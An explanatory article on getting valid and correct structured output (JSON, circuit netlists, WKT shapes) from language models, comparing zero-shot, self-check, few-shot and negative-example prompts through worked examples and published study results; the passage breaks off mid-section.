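# Zero-shot, few-shot and negative-example prompts for structured output, and whether self-checking makes it more valid

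## How a language model is asked for machine-readable output

Structured output is text from a language model that follows a format with fixed rules, so that a program can read it directly. Examples include JSON (a common notation for passing data between programs), queries in the database language SQL, and formal descriptions of electronic circuits. Developers use structured output to pull data out of documents, fill in records, and let a model operate other software. The simplest way to get it is to ask for it in the *prompt*, the written request to the model. A prompt can describe the format, show examples of it, show mistakes to avoid, or tell the model to check its own work.

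### Tokens and prompts

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the slightly longer text. The loop ends when the procedure picks a special token that marks the end. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the rule for a text of L tokens:

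$$P(x_1, \dots, x_L) = P(x_1) \cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P(x_L \mid x_1, \dots, x_{L-1})$$

The left side is the probability of the whole text, and the right side is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

Even a small chance of error per token adds up over a long output, which matters to anyone who needs exact formatting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 99.99 percent chance at each step of writing a token that the format allows. If we multiply these chances together, a 30-token record will be well formed 99.7 percent of the time, but a 3,000-token file only about 74 percent of the time.

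A language model follows instructions by predicting which tokens are likely to come next. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that the likely next tokens depend on the preceding text. The start of a paragraph is likely to lead to more of the paragraph, a question may lead to an answer, and an instruction tends to lead to a response that complies. Training on very large amounts of text makes a model partly able to follow instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that developers still have to tune a model before it follows them accurately.

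A prompt affects the output only as text that comes before it. Adding an example to the prompt changes the probabilities of later tokens, because they depend on that text, but it does not retrain the model or add a rule to it.

### The lamp order

Take a shop that receives this message: "please send two lamps to Oslo by 3 May". A clerk could act on it as it stands. The shop's ordering software cannot, because it looks for an item, a quantity, a city and a date, each under a fixed name. It needs something like this:

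```json
{"item": "lamp", "quantity": 2, "city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-05-03"}
```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out the grammar of a JSON object. Curly brackets surround pairs of a name and a value, with a colon after each name and a comma between pairs. Names and other strings go in double quotation marks, but numbers do not. A number cannot start with an extra zero, so 02 is invalid.

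A *parser* is a program that reads text by the rules of a format and either turns it into data that other software can use or reports an error. Now drop one character from the lamp record, the quotation mark after Oslo:

```text
{"item": "lamp", "quantity": 2, "city": "Oslo, "date": "2026-05-03"}
```

A person can easily read past this, but a parser reads from left to right and treats everything up to the next quotation mark, the one that should have opened "date", as part of the city. The city becomes "Oslo, ", including the comma and space. The next character is the letter d, where the grammar allows only a comma or a closing bracket, optionally preceded by blank space. The parser reports an error and returns no record, not even the item and quantity it had already read. If the programmer wrote no code to handle that error, the program stops.

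Some JSON parsers are stricter than others. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard for the same notation, advises against accepting text outside the grammar, while Bray lets a parser accept extensions. For instance, some parsers accept a comma before the closing bracket, although it is not legal JSON. The same model output can therefore work in one program and crash another.

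Besides leaving out punctuation, a model may write a conversational sentence before the record, which makes the output invalid from the first character, or it may produce valid JSON with a field missing. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, warns that malformed responses can break an application even with careful prompting, and lists syntax errors, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the causes. The list is fair, although Anthropic is promoting the feature as a remedy. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the software receiving the output, which needs strict adherence to a format, and the model, which generates text by a probabilistic process that guarantees no particular structure.

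### A schema for the order

The JSON grammar has no rule about lamps. It allows an order with no city, or with a quantity of "several". To rule those out, the shop needs a *schema*, a formal statement of the fields, types and limits that an output must respect. Here is the full schema for the order, in the widely used language JSON Schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item":     { "type": "string" },
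    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "city":     { "type": "string" },
    "date":     { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["item", "quantity", "city", "date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "properties" part gives each field a type. The quantity must be a whole number of at least 1, so the word "two" and the number 0 both fail. The "required" line makes all four fields compulsory, and the last line forbids any others, such as a "notes" field that the ordering software has no place for. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for a similar feature of its models, requires developers to make every field compulsory and forbid extra ones.

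A *validator* is a program that checks whether parsed data satisfy a schema. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines data as valid against a schema if they satisfy all of its constraints at every place in the data where a constraint applies.

The date line may not be enforced. Under the rules that Wright and colleagues set, "format" by default only describes what the string means. A validator may include a check for it, but the check must stay off until someone turns it on. Without the check, "3 May" and "soon" both pass as dates, but with it the string must have the form year-month-day. The lamp order example assumes that the shop has turned the check on.

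JSON Schema is not yet a formal internet standard. According to the project's own account, JSON Schema (2026), its team published every version as a draft intended for production use but never took one through the full standards process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Bray's JSON standard, has since taken up the work. According to the IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026), a working group started in April 2026 and is due to submit a proposed standard by the end of May 2027.

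Parsers and validators work on existing text. *Constrained decoding* instead blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes this as a mask that lowers the probability of each forbidden token to zero. The software has to compute a new mask after every token because the allowed tokens change. In the lamp record, an opening curly bracket is allowed at the start but not in the middle of a field name. After the name "quantity" and its colon, the mask allows digits and blocks quotation marks, so the model cannot write "two" there but can still write a wrong number, such as 3.

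Asking for a format in a prompt only requires sending the model text. Constrained decoding requires access to the generation loop, which a prompt writer may not have unless the model's provider offers constrained decoding as a feature.

### Four prompts for the same record

*Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) used four kinds of prompt to have language models write points, lines and polygons in a text notation. The lamp-order prompts below follow the same pattern, with wording adapted to the shop.

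The *zero-shot* prompt describes the task and the format and contains no worked example ("shot" here just means example):

```text
Turn the customer's message into a JSON record that follows
the schema. Reply with the record and nothing else.
The message arrived on 12 April 2026.
```

Schema: (the lamp-order schema, in full)

Message: please send two lamps to Oslo by 3 May
Record:
```

The prompt includes the arrival date because the customer gave no year and the record needs one. "Nothing else" is meant to stop the model from opening with a friendly sentence, and the geometry prompts contain much the same instruction. The prompt ends with "Record:" so that the most likely next token is the start of a record.

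The description still leaves some things open. For example, the schema accepts any string as the item, so "lamp" and "lamps" are both valid. If the shop's stock list includes "lamp" but not "lamps", looking up "lamps" will find no stock.

The *zero-shot prompt with a self-check* keeps all of this and adds an instruction before the message:

```text
Before you reply, draft the record and check your draft.
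Does it follow the schema? Does every value agree with the
message? Correct any mistake, then reply with the corrected
record and nothing else.
```

In a self-check, the model reviews its own output with no information from outside the model. Here it has the message, the schema and any draft it has produced, but no error report from a parser. If it misread the message the first time, it can only reread the same message. In the geometry study, too, the model was told to verify before giving its output. A developer could instead let the model answer first and ask for a review in a second prompt, which would still be a self-check.

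The prompt asks for a check, but "Reply with the record and nothing else" leaves no room for a written draft, unless the model has a separate stretch of reasoning before its answer. The model generates each token from the text before it, so an unwritten draft gives it nothing to work from. A reader cannot tell from the record alone whether the model made the check.

The *few-shot* prompt goes back to the zero-shot text and adds a few worked examples, each with an input and a correct output. *Foundations of Large Language Models* calls them demonstrations. These two go between the schema and the customer's message:

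```text
Message: I'd like four chairs delivered to Bergen by 20 June
Record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 4, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}

Message: one desk for Turku, needed by 9 May
Record: {"item": "desk", "quantity": 1, "city": "Turku", "date": "2026-05-09"}
```

These examples show, without stating a rule, that "lamps" should become "lamp", since "four chairs" has become "chair". They also show a number word becoming a digit and a missing year being filled in. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a guide for developers, illustrates the same idea with a phone's specifications. Its sample answer to a zero-shot prompt labels the memory size "RAM", but when the prompt includes an example with lower-case names, the sample answer uses "ram". Software that looks up fields by exact name would treat these as two different fields.

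The guide also advises developers to keep clear instructions alongside the examples, because a model may pick up an unintended pattern. For instance, both of the shop's examples are for furniture and both cities are Nordic. The format requires neither, but the examples don't show that, so the few-shot prompt keeps the full description and the schema.

The *few-shot prompt with a negative example* adds a worked example with a wrong output and a label that marks it as wrong. The geometry study put the two side by side under the labels "Good Response" and "Bad Response". For the shop, the Bergen example becomes:

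```text
Message: I'd like four chairs delivered to Bergen by 20 June
Good record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": 4, "city": "Bergen", "date": "2026-06-20"}
Bad record: {"item": "chair", "quantity": "four", "city": "Bergen", "date": "20 June"}
```

The Turku example is unchanged except for its label, which is now "Good record", and the prompt now ends with "Good record:". The bad record is legal JSON, but its quantity is a word and its date has the wrong form. The developer has to choose which mistake to show. A bad record with a quantity of 20 would have satisfied the schema and shown a different mistake, taking a number from the wrong part of the message. Whichever mistake the developer chooses, the bad record becomes part of the text that the model's next tokens depend on, and only the word "Bad" marks it as a pattern not to copy.

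Each addition can be tested by comparing two prompts. The two zero-shot prompts differ only in that one includes a self-check. One of the two few-shot prompts adds a bad record and the labels that go with it. The plain few-shot prompt adds correct examples to the plain zero-shot prompt.

A shop choosing one of the four prompts would want to know which gives more valid output and which gives more correct output. Output is valid if it passes a stated mechanical check, such as a parser, a schema or something stricter, and a record is correct if it matches what the customer asked for. The two answers may differ. Suppose a customer orders two lamps, to be delivered to Oslo by 3 May 2026. A record with the right city and date but three lamps can pass the parser and the validator, though the quantity is wrong. The sentence "Two lamps, to Oslo, by 3 May 2026" has every detail right, but the ordering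 software cannot read it.

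## What counts as valid and what counts as correct

To compare prompts, we need to know which check an output passed. Parsing and fitting the schema are the first two of five levels:

1. *It parses.* A parser for the format reads the text without an error.
2. *It fits the schema.* Every required field is there, and every value has an allowed type and size.
3. *It obeys the rules of its domain.* These rules come from the subject matter, and the schema leaves them out. For instance, a delivery date has to exist on the calendar, and the shop has to stock the item.
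4. *It runs.* The software that receives the output carries it out without reporting an error.
5. *It matches the request.* The customer gets what the message asked for.

An output can be valid at any of the first four levels. The fifth level is correctness, which the ordering software can't test because it receives only the record, not the customer's message.

These are the results of checking some possible outputs for the message "please send two lamps to Oslo by 3 May". A dash marks a check the shop never reaches.

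| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Obeys domain rules | Runs | Matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quotation mark after Oslo | no | – | – | – | yes |
| Quantity "two" | yes | no | – | – | yes |
| Date 2026-02-30 | yes | depends on the validator | no | depends on the software | no |
| Quantity 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quantity 2, date 2026-05-03 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

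Anyone in the shop could read the quantity "two" correctly, but the schema rejects it.

The date is more awkward because validators treat it differently. A strict validator checks the number of days in each month and rejects 30 February. Others check only the pattern of digits, so they accept 2026-02-30. If the shop has no calendar check of its own, the date reaches the ordering software. Some date libraries then report an error, but others carry the extra days into March and store 2 March, so the order runs with a different delivery date from the one written.

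The developer partly decides which rules belong in the schema and which are domain rules. If the shop put its stock list in the schema, the item "lamps" would fail the schema check instead of a later stock check.

The order for three lamps passes every mechanical check. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how often output passes such checks but is wrong, using 300 invented restaurant orders, each with one right answer fixed in advance. Four open models got the schema as text in the prompt. The best, gpt-oss-120b, fitted the schema every time and matched the right answer in 83.0 percent of cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B also fitted the schema every time, but was right in only 31.3 percent.

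Schema validity can be a poor way to rank models. Of the two smallest models, Gemma-2-2B matched the schema in 91.7 percent of cases but never gave a correct answer, while Llama-3.1-8B matched it in only 68.7 percent but was correct in 31.7 percent.

Some of Li's examples come from runs that also enforced the schema during generation. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen's record had avocado in both. The restaurant sells the order Qwen recorded, so only comparing the record with the request would catch the mistake. Another customer asked for pineapple on a burger. The menu doesn't offer it, but Qwen's record included it anyway, and a check against the menu would have caught this. Li's scoring is strict (leaving out a default size counts as wrong), so some of the failures are minor.

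### Validity and accuracy in one formula

The share of outputs that are both usable and right is a product of two rates:

$$P(\text{valid and correct}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid})$$

The last term is accuracy among valid outputs only. "Valid" can mean passing any of the mechanical checks, as long as the check is the same throughout.

A prompt can raise the validity rate and lower the accuracy among valid outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop tries three prompts on the same 100 messages:

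| Prompt | Valid | Valid and correct | Valid but wrong | Accuracy among valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| Detailed | 96 | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| Poor examples | 96 | 60 | 36 | 62.5% |

The detailed prompt may not have made any record worse. It produced 26 more valid records, perhaps from long and tangled messages, but only 9 of these were correct, which lowered the average. The prompt with poor examples did make some records worse, since it gave fewer correct records than the plain prompt. Perhaps all its examples had a quantity of 1 and the model copied that. A shop that measured only validity would rate the two prompts equally.

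Even the detailed prompt isn't clearly better than the plain one. The plain prompt causes 30 visible failures, and a clerk can type in those orders by hand. The detailed prompt causes only 4, but 24 wrong orders go out instead of 7. Which prompt is better depends on how much a wrong delivery costs.

Two studies of constrained decoding measured a shift of this kind. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that constrained decoding raised small models' schema validity from 61.5 to 100 percent, while the share of outputs both valid and correct fell from 12.0 to 11.0 percent. Accuracy among valid outputs, which is the second share divided by the first, therefore fell from about 19.5 to 11.0 percent. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found that enforcing the schema on top of the same prompt cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18, but fully correct outputs also fell slightly,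 from 7,791 to 7,646. The same formula applies whether a prompt or a decoder raises the validity rate.

The opposite case, right answers in an unusable form, can be just as extreme. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems with a short prompt asking for JSON. The model got 95.7 percent of the answers right, but none of its outputs were valid JSON because it put every record inside a *code fence*, a line of three backticks above and below that chat programs use to display code. A JSON parser stops at the first backtick. After an automatic prompt optimiser added an explicit ban on fences, among other changes, 95.2 percent of outputs were both valid and correct. Formatting improved with almost no loss of accuracy, so the trade-off in the shop example is not inevitable.

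### Circuits that run and are wrong

Each level of checking is not always stricter than the one before, though the levels appear that way in the lamp table. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, design 150 circuits from descriptions in Persian, English or Spanish. The model wrote each circuit as a list of components, with each component's type, value and the *nodes* (connection points) that its terminals, or pins, attach to. Other software turned the list into a *netlist*, the text that circuit simulators read, and ran it in the simulator ngspice.

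A structural check, which is a domain rule in the terms used above, ran between the schema check and the simulator. It checked that the circuit had a ground node, that every pin connected to something else, and that no power source had its terminals shorted together. The results below are for the finished circuits, after the system had sent many of the faulty ones back to the model for repair.

| Check | Circuits that passed | Share of 150 |
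|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 147 | 98.0% |
| Passes the structural check | 124 | 82.7% |
| Runs in ngspice | 133 | 88.7% |
| Has the requested components | 111 | 74.0% |

More circuits ran in ngspice than passed the structural check, which couldn't happen if passing that check were necessary for running. Both checks were passed by 117 circuits, while 16 failed the structural check but ran, 7 passed it but failed in ngspice, and 10 failed both.

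Of the sixteen, twelve had exactly the requested components, with one terminal connected to nothing. To see what such a fault does, Hedayati Pirouzan built a *voltage divider*, two resistors in a row that split a voltage between them. No language model took part in this test. The correct netlist has three working lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `V1 in 0 5` | A 5-volt source between the node "in" and node 0, the ground |
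| `R1 in a 1k` | A 1,000-ohm resistor from "in" to "a" |
| `R2 a 0 1k` | A 1,000-ohm resistor from "a" to the ground |

The current flows through both resistors, 2,000 ohms in all, so it is 5 / 2,000 = 0.0025 amperes. The voltage drops by 0.0025 × 1,000 = 2.50 volts across the first resistor, which leaves 2.50 volts at node "a".

In the faulty version, the last line is `R2 a b 1k`, and nothing else connects to node "b". No current can flow, so the first resistor drops no voltage and node "a" sits at the full 5.00 volts. The simulator reports this voltage without an error or a warning. The result is correct for the faulty circuit, but the designer wanted a different circuit. The structural check finds the fault because only one pin touches node "b".

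The faulty divider would also pass the components check, since it has one source and two resistors as requested. That check only compares parts lists, so a broken amplifier with the right parts would pass too. The 74.0 percent is therefore not the share of circuits that did what the description asked, which nobody measured.

The seven failures in the other direction come at least partly from a gap in the structural check. The check counts the pins at each node, so a node between two capacitors passes because it has two pins. But capacitors block steady current, which leaves that node cut off when ngspice tries to calculate the steady voltages. The equations then have no unique solution and the run stops.

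Even whether a circuit "runs" depends on how it is simulated. An early version of the test required a steady state from oscillators, which never settle, so it marked down circuits that the full system simulated correctly.

The schema can also reject a correct component. Of the three circuits that failed it, one was a reply in Spanish prose. The other two contained a relay and a zener diode, which the requests had asked for but the schema had no type for. The software could have made the output valid by replacing the relay with a switch, but the simulator would then have run the wrong circuit without reporting an error.

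All 150 circuits from a stronger model passed the structural check, and 99.3 percent of them ran. The 10.7 percent share (16 of 150) of circuits that were structurally broken but still ran is therefore specific to gpt-4o-mini and shouldn't be read as a general rate. The capacitor problem remained, and the same circuit failed with the same error under both models.

### Why one validity rate misleads

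A single validity rate can leave out a lot, even when everyone agrees on how to check validity. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied outputs that didn't match schemas written in Pydantic, a Python library for defining data formats and checking data against them. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered general and financial questions in three steps: identify the people and things in the question, list facts about them, and write an answer. The prompt for each step included that step's schema. After a failure, the model was given the error message and up to three more attempts.

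Out of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2 percent. A program sorted them by fixed rules:

| Main failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length outside the limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
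| Other parsing error | 1 | 0.1% |

Verma labelled 100 failures without seeing the program's answers and agreed with the program on 69 of them. Over half of the disagreements were about text that was slightly too long, which is hard to judge by eye.

One of the pattern failures was `888_7th_avenue`. The schema required identifiers of 3 to 31 characters that start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. The model's identifier is faithful to the original name, which is a street address, but it starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the prompt had no instruction to add "building". A person might well call the model's answer correct, yet it counts as a schema failure, just like a reply with no JSON.

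Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. The overall failure rate is 28.2 percent, but it falls to 9.3 percent when that model is excluded.

Models with similar rates also fail for different reasons. These three have overlapping margins of error:

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure | Share of that model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern | 66.7% |
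| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length outside the limits | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | The schema itself instead of data | 72.5% |

A developer can't tell from the rates alone which fix each of the three needs. A higher length limit would help Sonnet 4.6 but not GPT-4o, which needs to be told to fill in the schema instead of repeating it.

Verma tested the length limits by rechecking Sonnet 4.6's 178 stored outputs against a schema with higher limits. Failures fell from 28 to 10, though the outputs were the same. Many of the overruns had been small, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. A validity rate therefore depends partly on the schema, so readers can't directly compare rates from studies that use different schemas.

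Code fences can hide a second fault. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs, only 327 (48.0 percent) passed. The other 354 had another fault inside the fence, nearly always a length violation, which the parser had not reported because it stopped at the backticks.

Telling a model to leave out the fence doesn't always work, either. All of Verma's prompts forbade fences, but Haiku 4.5 still used them in all 475 first attempts under the basic prompt. This contrasts with the result that Galeone and colleagues got with GPT-4o.

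Hidden faults also make comparisons of prompts easy to misread. Verma tested three prompts on Haiku 4.5: the basic prompt, one with a more forceful ban on fences, and one with examples. The percentages are shares of all attempts, including retries.

| | Basic | Forceful | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Failed with a code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
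| Failed mainly on length | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Broke a length limit, counting inside fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

Length failures rose from 14.4 to 22.7 percent with the examples when only main failures were counted, probably because removing the fences let the validator detect text that was already too long. When violations inside fences are included, as in the last row, the share was about the same for both prompts, at 37.8 percent with the basic prompt and 36.9 percent with the examples.

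The lower failure rates are weak evidence that either new prompt works better. Verma tested the new prompts later than the basic one, on far fewer attempts and without matching the questions, and doesn't conclude which prompt is best. Verma calls the prompt with examples "few-shot", but it contains one correct record and the same record in a code fence, labelled as incorrect. That makes it a negative-example prompt, and there is no version with only the correct record to compare it to. Both records are placeholders with no question to answer, so they show the format but not the task.

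### Schema compliance against correct values

Verma checked only the form of the outputs. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) checked both form and content for 21 models. Each test gives a model a text, a question and a schema, and compares the output with a known answer. The benchmark has 5,000 tests on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on meetings. The models got text in every case, so the scores don't depend on how well they read images or understand speech.

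The main score, value accuracy, is the share of values that match the answer exactly. An output that fails the schema scores zero on all its values, so this score combines validity and correctness. A stricter score counts only records with every value right.

| Model, on Wikipedia passages | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Whole record correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
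| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never breaks the schema, but more than half of its records contain at least one value that doesn't match. GLM-4.7 breaks the schema more often but produces more fully correct records. By the formula above, about 54 percent of GLM-4.7's valid records are fully correct, compared with about 49 percent of GPT-5.4's.

The two measures diverge even further when the source text changes. On Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-30B's output fitted the schema in 98.8 percent of cases and had a value accuracy of 77.8 percent. On meeting transcripts, which are about eight times as long, the schema figure rose slightly to 99.1 percent, while value accuracy fell to 19.7 percent.

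In one meeting, a product's target age was "15 to 35 years", but a model wrote "25 to 35", a real error that schema validation would not catch. Exact matching catches it, but also gives zero for harmless differences, such as "First of December" instead of "December 1st", or the right items in a different order. Singh and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words. On meetings, the best model gets 46.4 percent by that score and 23.7 percent by exact matching. Wording may therefore explain a good part of the gap between the model's exact-match score and its schema compliance of 86.0 percent, though 46.4 percent is still far below that.

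Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which has its own model in the ranking, and they turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Neither fact explains much of a gap that appears in all 21 models, although reasoning might have narrowed it.

Correctness is also harder to measure than validity. A schema check needs only the output and the schema, but a correctness check needs an answer key, which may contain mistakes. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in the answer keys of every structured-output dataset its authors studied. Singh and colleagues estimate from samples that about 3 percent of their Wikipedia records contain an error. The half-point difference in value accuracy between GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4 is too small to rank the two models.

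## The experiment that compared all four prompts

Correctness is easier to check in geometry than in a meeting transcript, because software can calculate whether one shape lies inside another. In *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, Yuhan Ji, Song Gao and three colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write shapes as text with each of the four prompts. Geographic software then checked whether each text parsed and whether the shape had the requested relation to another shape.

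### Shapes as text

The notation is *well-known text*, or WKT. A point is a pair of coordinates, a line is a list of points, and a polygon is a list of points that ends where it began:

| WKT | Shape |
|---|---|
| `POINT (2 2)` | A single point |
| `LINESTRING (0 0, 4 0, 4 4)` | A path with one corner |
| `POLYGON ((0 0, 4 0, 4 4, 0 4, 0 0))` | A square with sides of length 4 |

Suppose the request is for a point *within* that square. Here are four possible answers:

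| Answer | Parses | Relation to the square | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `POINT (2 2)` | yes | within | yes |
| `POINT (4 2)` | yes | touches | no |
| `POINT (5 2)` | yes | disjoint (no shared point) | no |
| `POINT (2, 2)` | no | – | – |

The last answer has a comma between the coordinates, which WKT doesn't allow, although a person would read it as the middle of the square.

`POINT (4 2)` is on the square's right-hand edge, so by the formal definitions it touches the square but is not within it, though in everyday speech it might count as "in" the square. The definitions divide a shape into an interior and a boundary, and everything else is its exterior. One shape is within another if no part of it lies outside the other and their interiors share at least one point. A point on the edge meets only the square's boundary, so it fails the second condition.

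The study used seven relations. Besides within, touches and disjoint, they were equals, contains, overlaps and crosses.

### The test set and the four prompts

Ji and colleagues used roads, points of interest, land parcels and census areas from Madison, Wisconsin. Each test case was a *triplet* of two shapes and the relation between them. They left out "disjoint", since most pairs of places in a city are disjoint. The other six relations allow only 26 combinations of relation and shape types, because some are impossible (a point can't contain a polygon, for instance). The test set had 40 triplets for each combination, 1,040 in total.

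The researchers gave GPT-4 one shape and the relation, and asked it to write a second shape that satisfied the relation. They set the *temperature* to 0.7. This setting controls how often the sampling procedure picks a less likely token, and a value near 0 makes the output almost the same every time. At 0.7, the same prompt can produce a different shape on each run, so chance accounts for part of any difference between two prompts.

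All four prompts shared a template. It described the task and instructed the model to provide only the WKT "and nothing else". It also instructed the model to make sure that the WKT was valid, that the shape had the requested relation, and that the relation was possible for the two types of shape. The prompts differed in what they added:

| Prompt | Addition to the template |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing |
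| Zero-shot with self-check | An instruction to verify the relation before giving the output |
| Few-shot | A few queries with correct shapes, for the same relation and type of given shape |
| Few-shot with negative examples | The correct examples, plus shapes that did not answer the query |

With the square from above, an example in the last prompt would look like this:

```text
Retrieve a Point which is within POLYGON ((0 0, 4 0, 4 4, 0 4, 0 0))
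Good Response: POINT (2 2)
Bad Response: POINT (4 2)
```

This bad response is valid WKT but has the wrong relation. The study's own bad responses were probably similar, because the researchers describe them as incorrect responses to the query, not as malformed WKT. If so, those examples didn't show the model any syntax errors to avoid.

The two zero-shot prompts were also more alike than their names suggest. The shared template already told the model to make sure that the relation held, so the self-check mainly made this a first step. As in the lamp prompt, the "nothing else" rule may also have kept the model from writing that step out. This is an inference, because Ji and colleagues print one template for all four prompts and describe the self-check in a single sentence. But in another task, where they wanted written reasoning, they replaced the rule with an instruction to end on a line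 starting "ANSWER:", and the shape template has no such alternative.

### Results for the four prompts

| Prompt | Valid WKT | Right relation | Average distance of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.999 | 0.763 | 1.142 |
| Zero-shot with self-check | 0.998 | 0.755 | 1.075 |
| Few-shot | 0.996 | 0.728 | 1.177 |
| Few-shot with negative examples | 0.997 | 0.754 | 1.212 |

The plain zero-shot prompt did best on both validity and correctness, and the few-shot prompt did worst on both. The type of shape was right every time under all four prompts.

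The last column shows how far off the wrong relations were. Imagine two separate polygons sliding together: they start out disjoint, then touch, then overlap. Each change is one step. If the request was for an overlapping polygon, one that only touches is a miss of one step, and a disjoint one is a miss of two. The averages are close to 1, so most misses landed on a neighbouring relation. (The column must leave out the correct shapes, which have a distance of 0. Otherwise the misses would have to be four or five steps off on average.)

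### How much of the difference could be luck

Ji and colleagues don't state how many outputs each rate is based on. The most likely number is 1,040, one for each triplet. With that total, 1, 2, 4 and 3 failures would give the four validity rates in the table after rounding. Other totals would fit too, so 1,040 is an assumption.

On that assumption, the zero-shot prompt had the highest validity rate, with one failure, and the few-shot prompt had the lowest, with four. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five failures would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen 37.5 percent of the time.

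For the relations, we can compare the difference between two prompts with its *standard error*, the typical size of a difference that luck alone would produce:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.763 \times 0.237}{1040} + \frac{0.728 \times 0.272}{1040}} \approx 0.019$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct relations for the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and n is the number of outputs for each. The difference is 0.035, or about 36 outputs, which is 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two standard errors before they treat a difference as real. The other comparisons give weaker evidence. Adding the self-check lowered the share by 0.4 standard errors, and adding negative examples to the few-shot prompt raised it by 1.4.

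The 1.8 also overstates the evidence that the prompts differ, because it comes from the largest of the six differences between pairs of prompts. If all four prompts were equally good, about a quarter of such experiments would still show a gap this large between the best and worst prompts.

The formula treats the two sets of outputs as unrelated, but both prompts were presumably tested on the same queries, so a more sensitive test might give a different answer. A *McNemar test*, which *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026) used on geometry problems, counts only the queries where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. If there were 100 of these, and the zero-shot prompt succeeded on 68 and the few-shot prompt on 32, the difference of 36 would be 3.6 standard errors (36 divided by the square root of 100), which is strong evidence. The same difference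 would be only 1.8 standard errors if there were 400 such queries, split 218 to 182, and the published totals are consistent with either case.

The distances are weak evidence that the self-check made misses smaller. If every miss was one or two steps off, about 35 of the zero-shot misses were two steps off, compared with about 19 under the self-check. The difference is roughly 2.4 standard errors, but it depends on that assumption and is one comparison picked out of many. The self-check also produced slightly more misses overall.

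### The ceiling on validity

The zero-shot prompt had only about one parsing failure in 1,040 outputs, so even a perfect prompt could have improved on it by just one output. This is a *ceiling effect*, where a score starts so near its maximum that a test can hardly show an improvement. The validity column therefore shows that GPT-4 didn't need examples or self-checks to write a single shape in WKT, not that they are useless for validity.

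About 24 percent of the relations were wrong under the zero-shot prompt, which left plenty of room to improve, but none of the three additions raised the share that were right. A test of this size would probably have detected a true gain of five percentage points or more, so the result is evidence against a large benefit for GPT-4 on this task, though it can't rule out a small one.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

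Many of the errors seem to come from how GPT-4 built its shapes. It did well when asked for a polygon that contains a given shape, but struggled to write a shape within a given polygon. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model reusing coordinates from the given shape. That would explain the pattern in the square example, where a copied corner such as `POINT (4 0)` touches the square but isn't within it.

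Closed lines caused another kind of error. Take the outline of the square, written as a line:

```text
LINESTRING (0 0, 4 0, 4 4, 0 4, 0 0)
```

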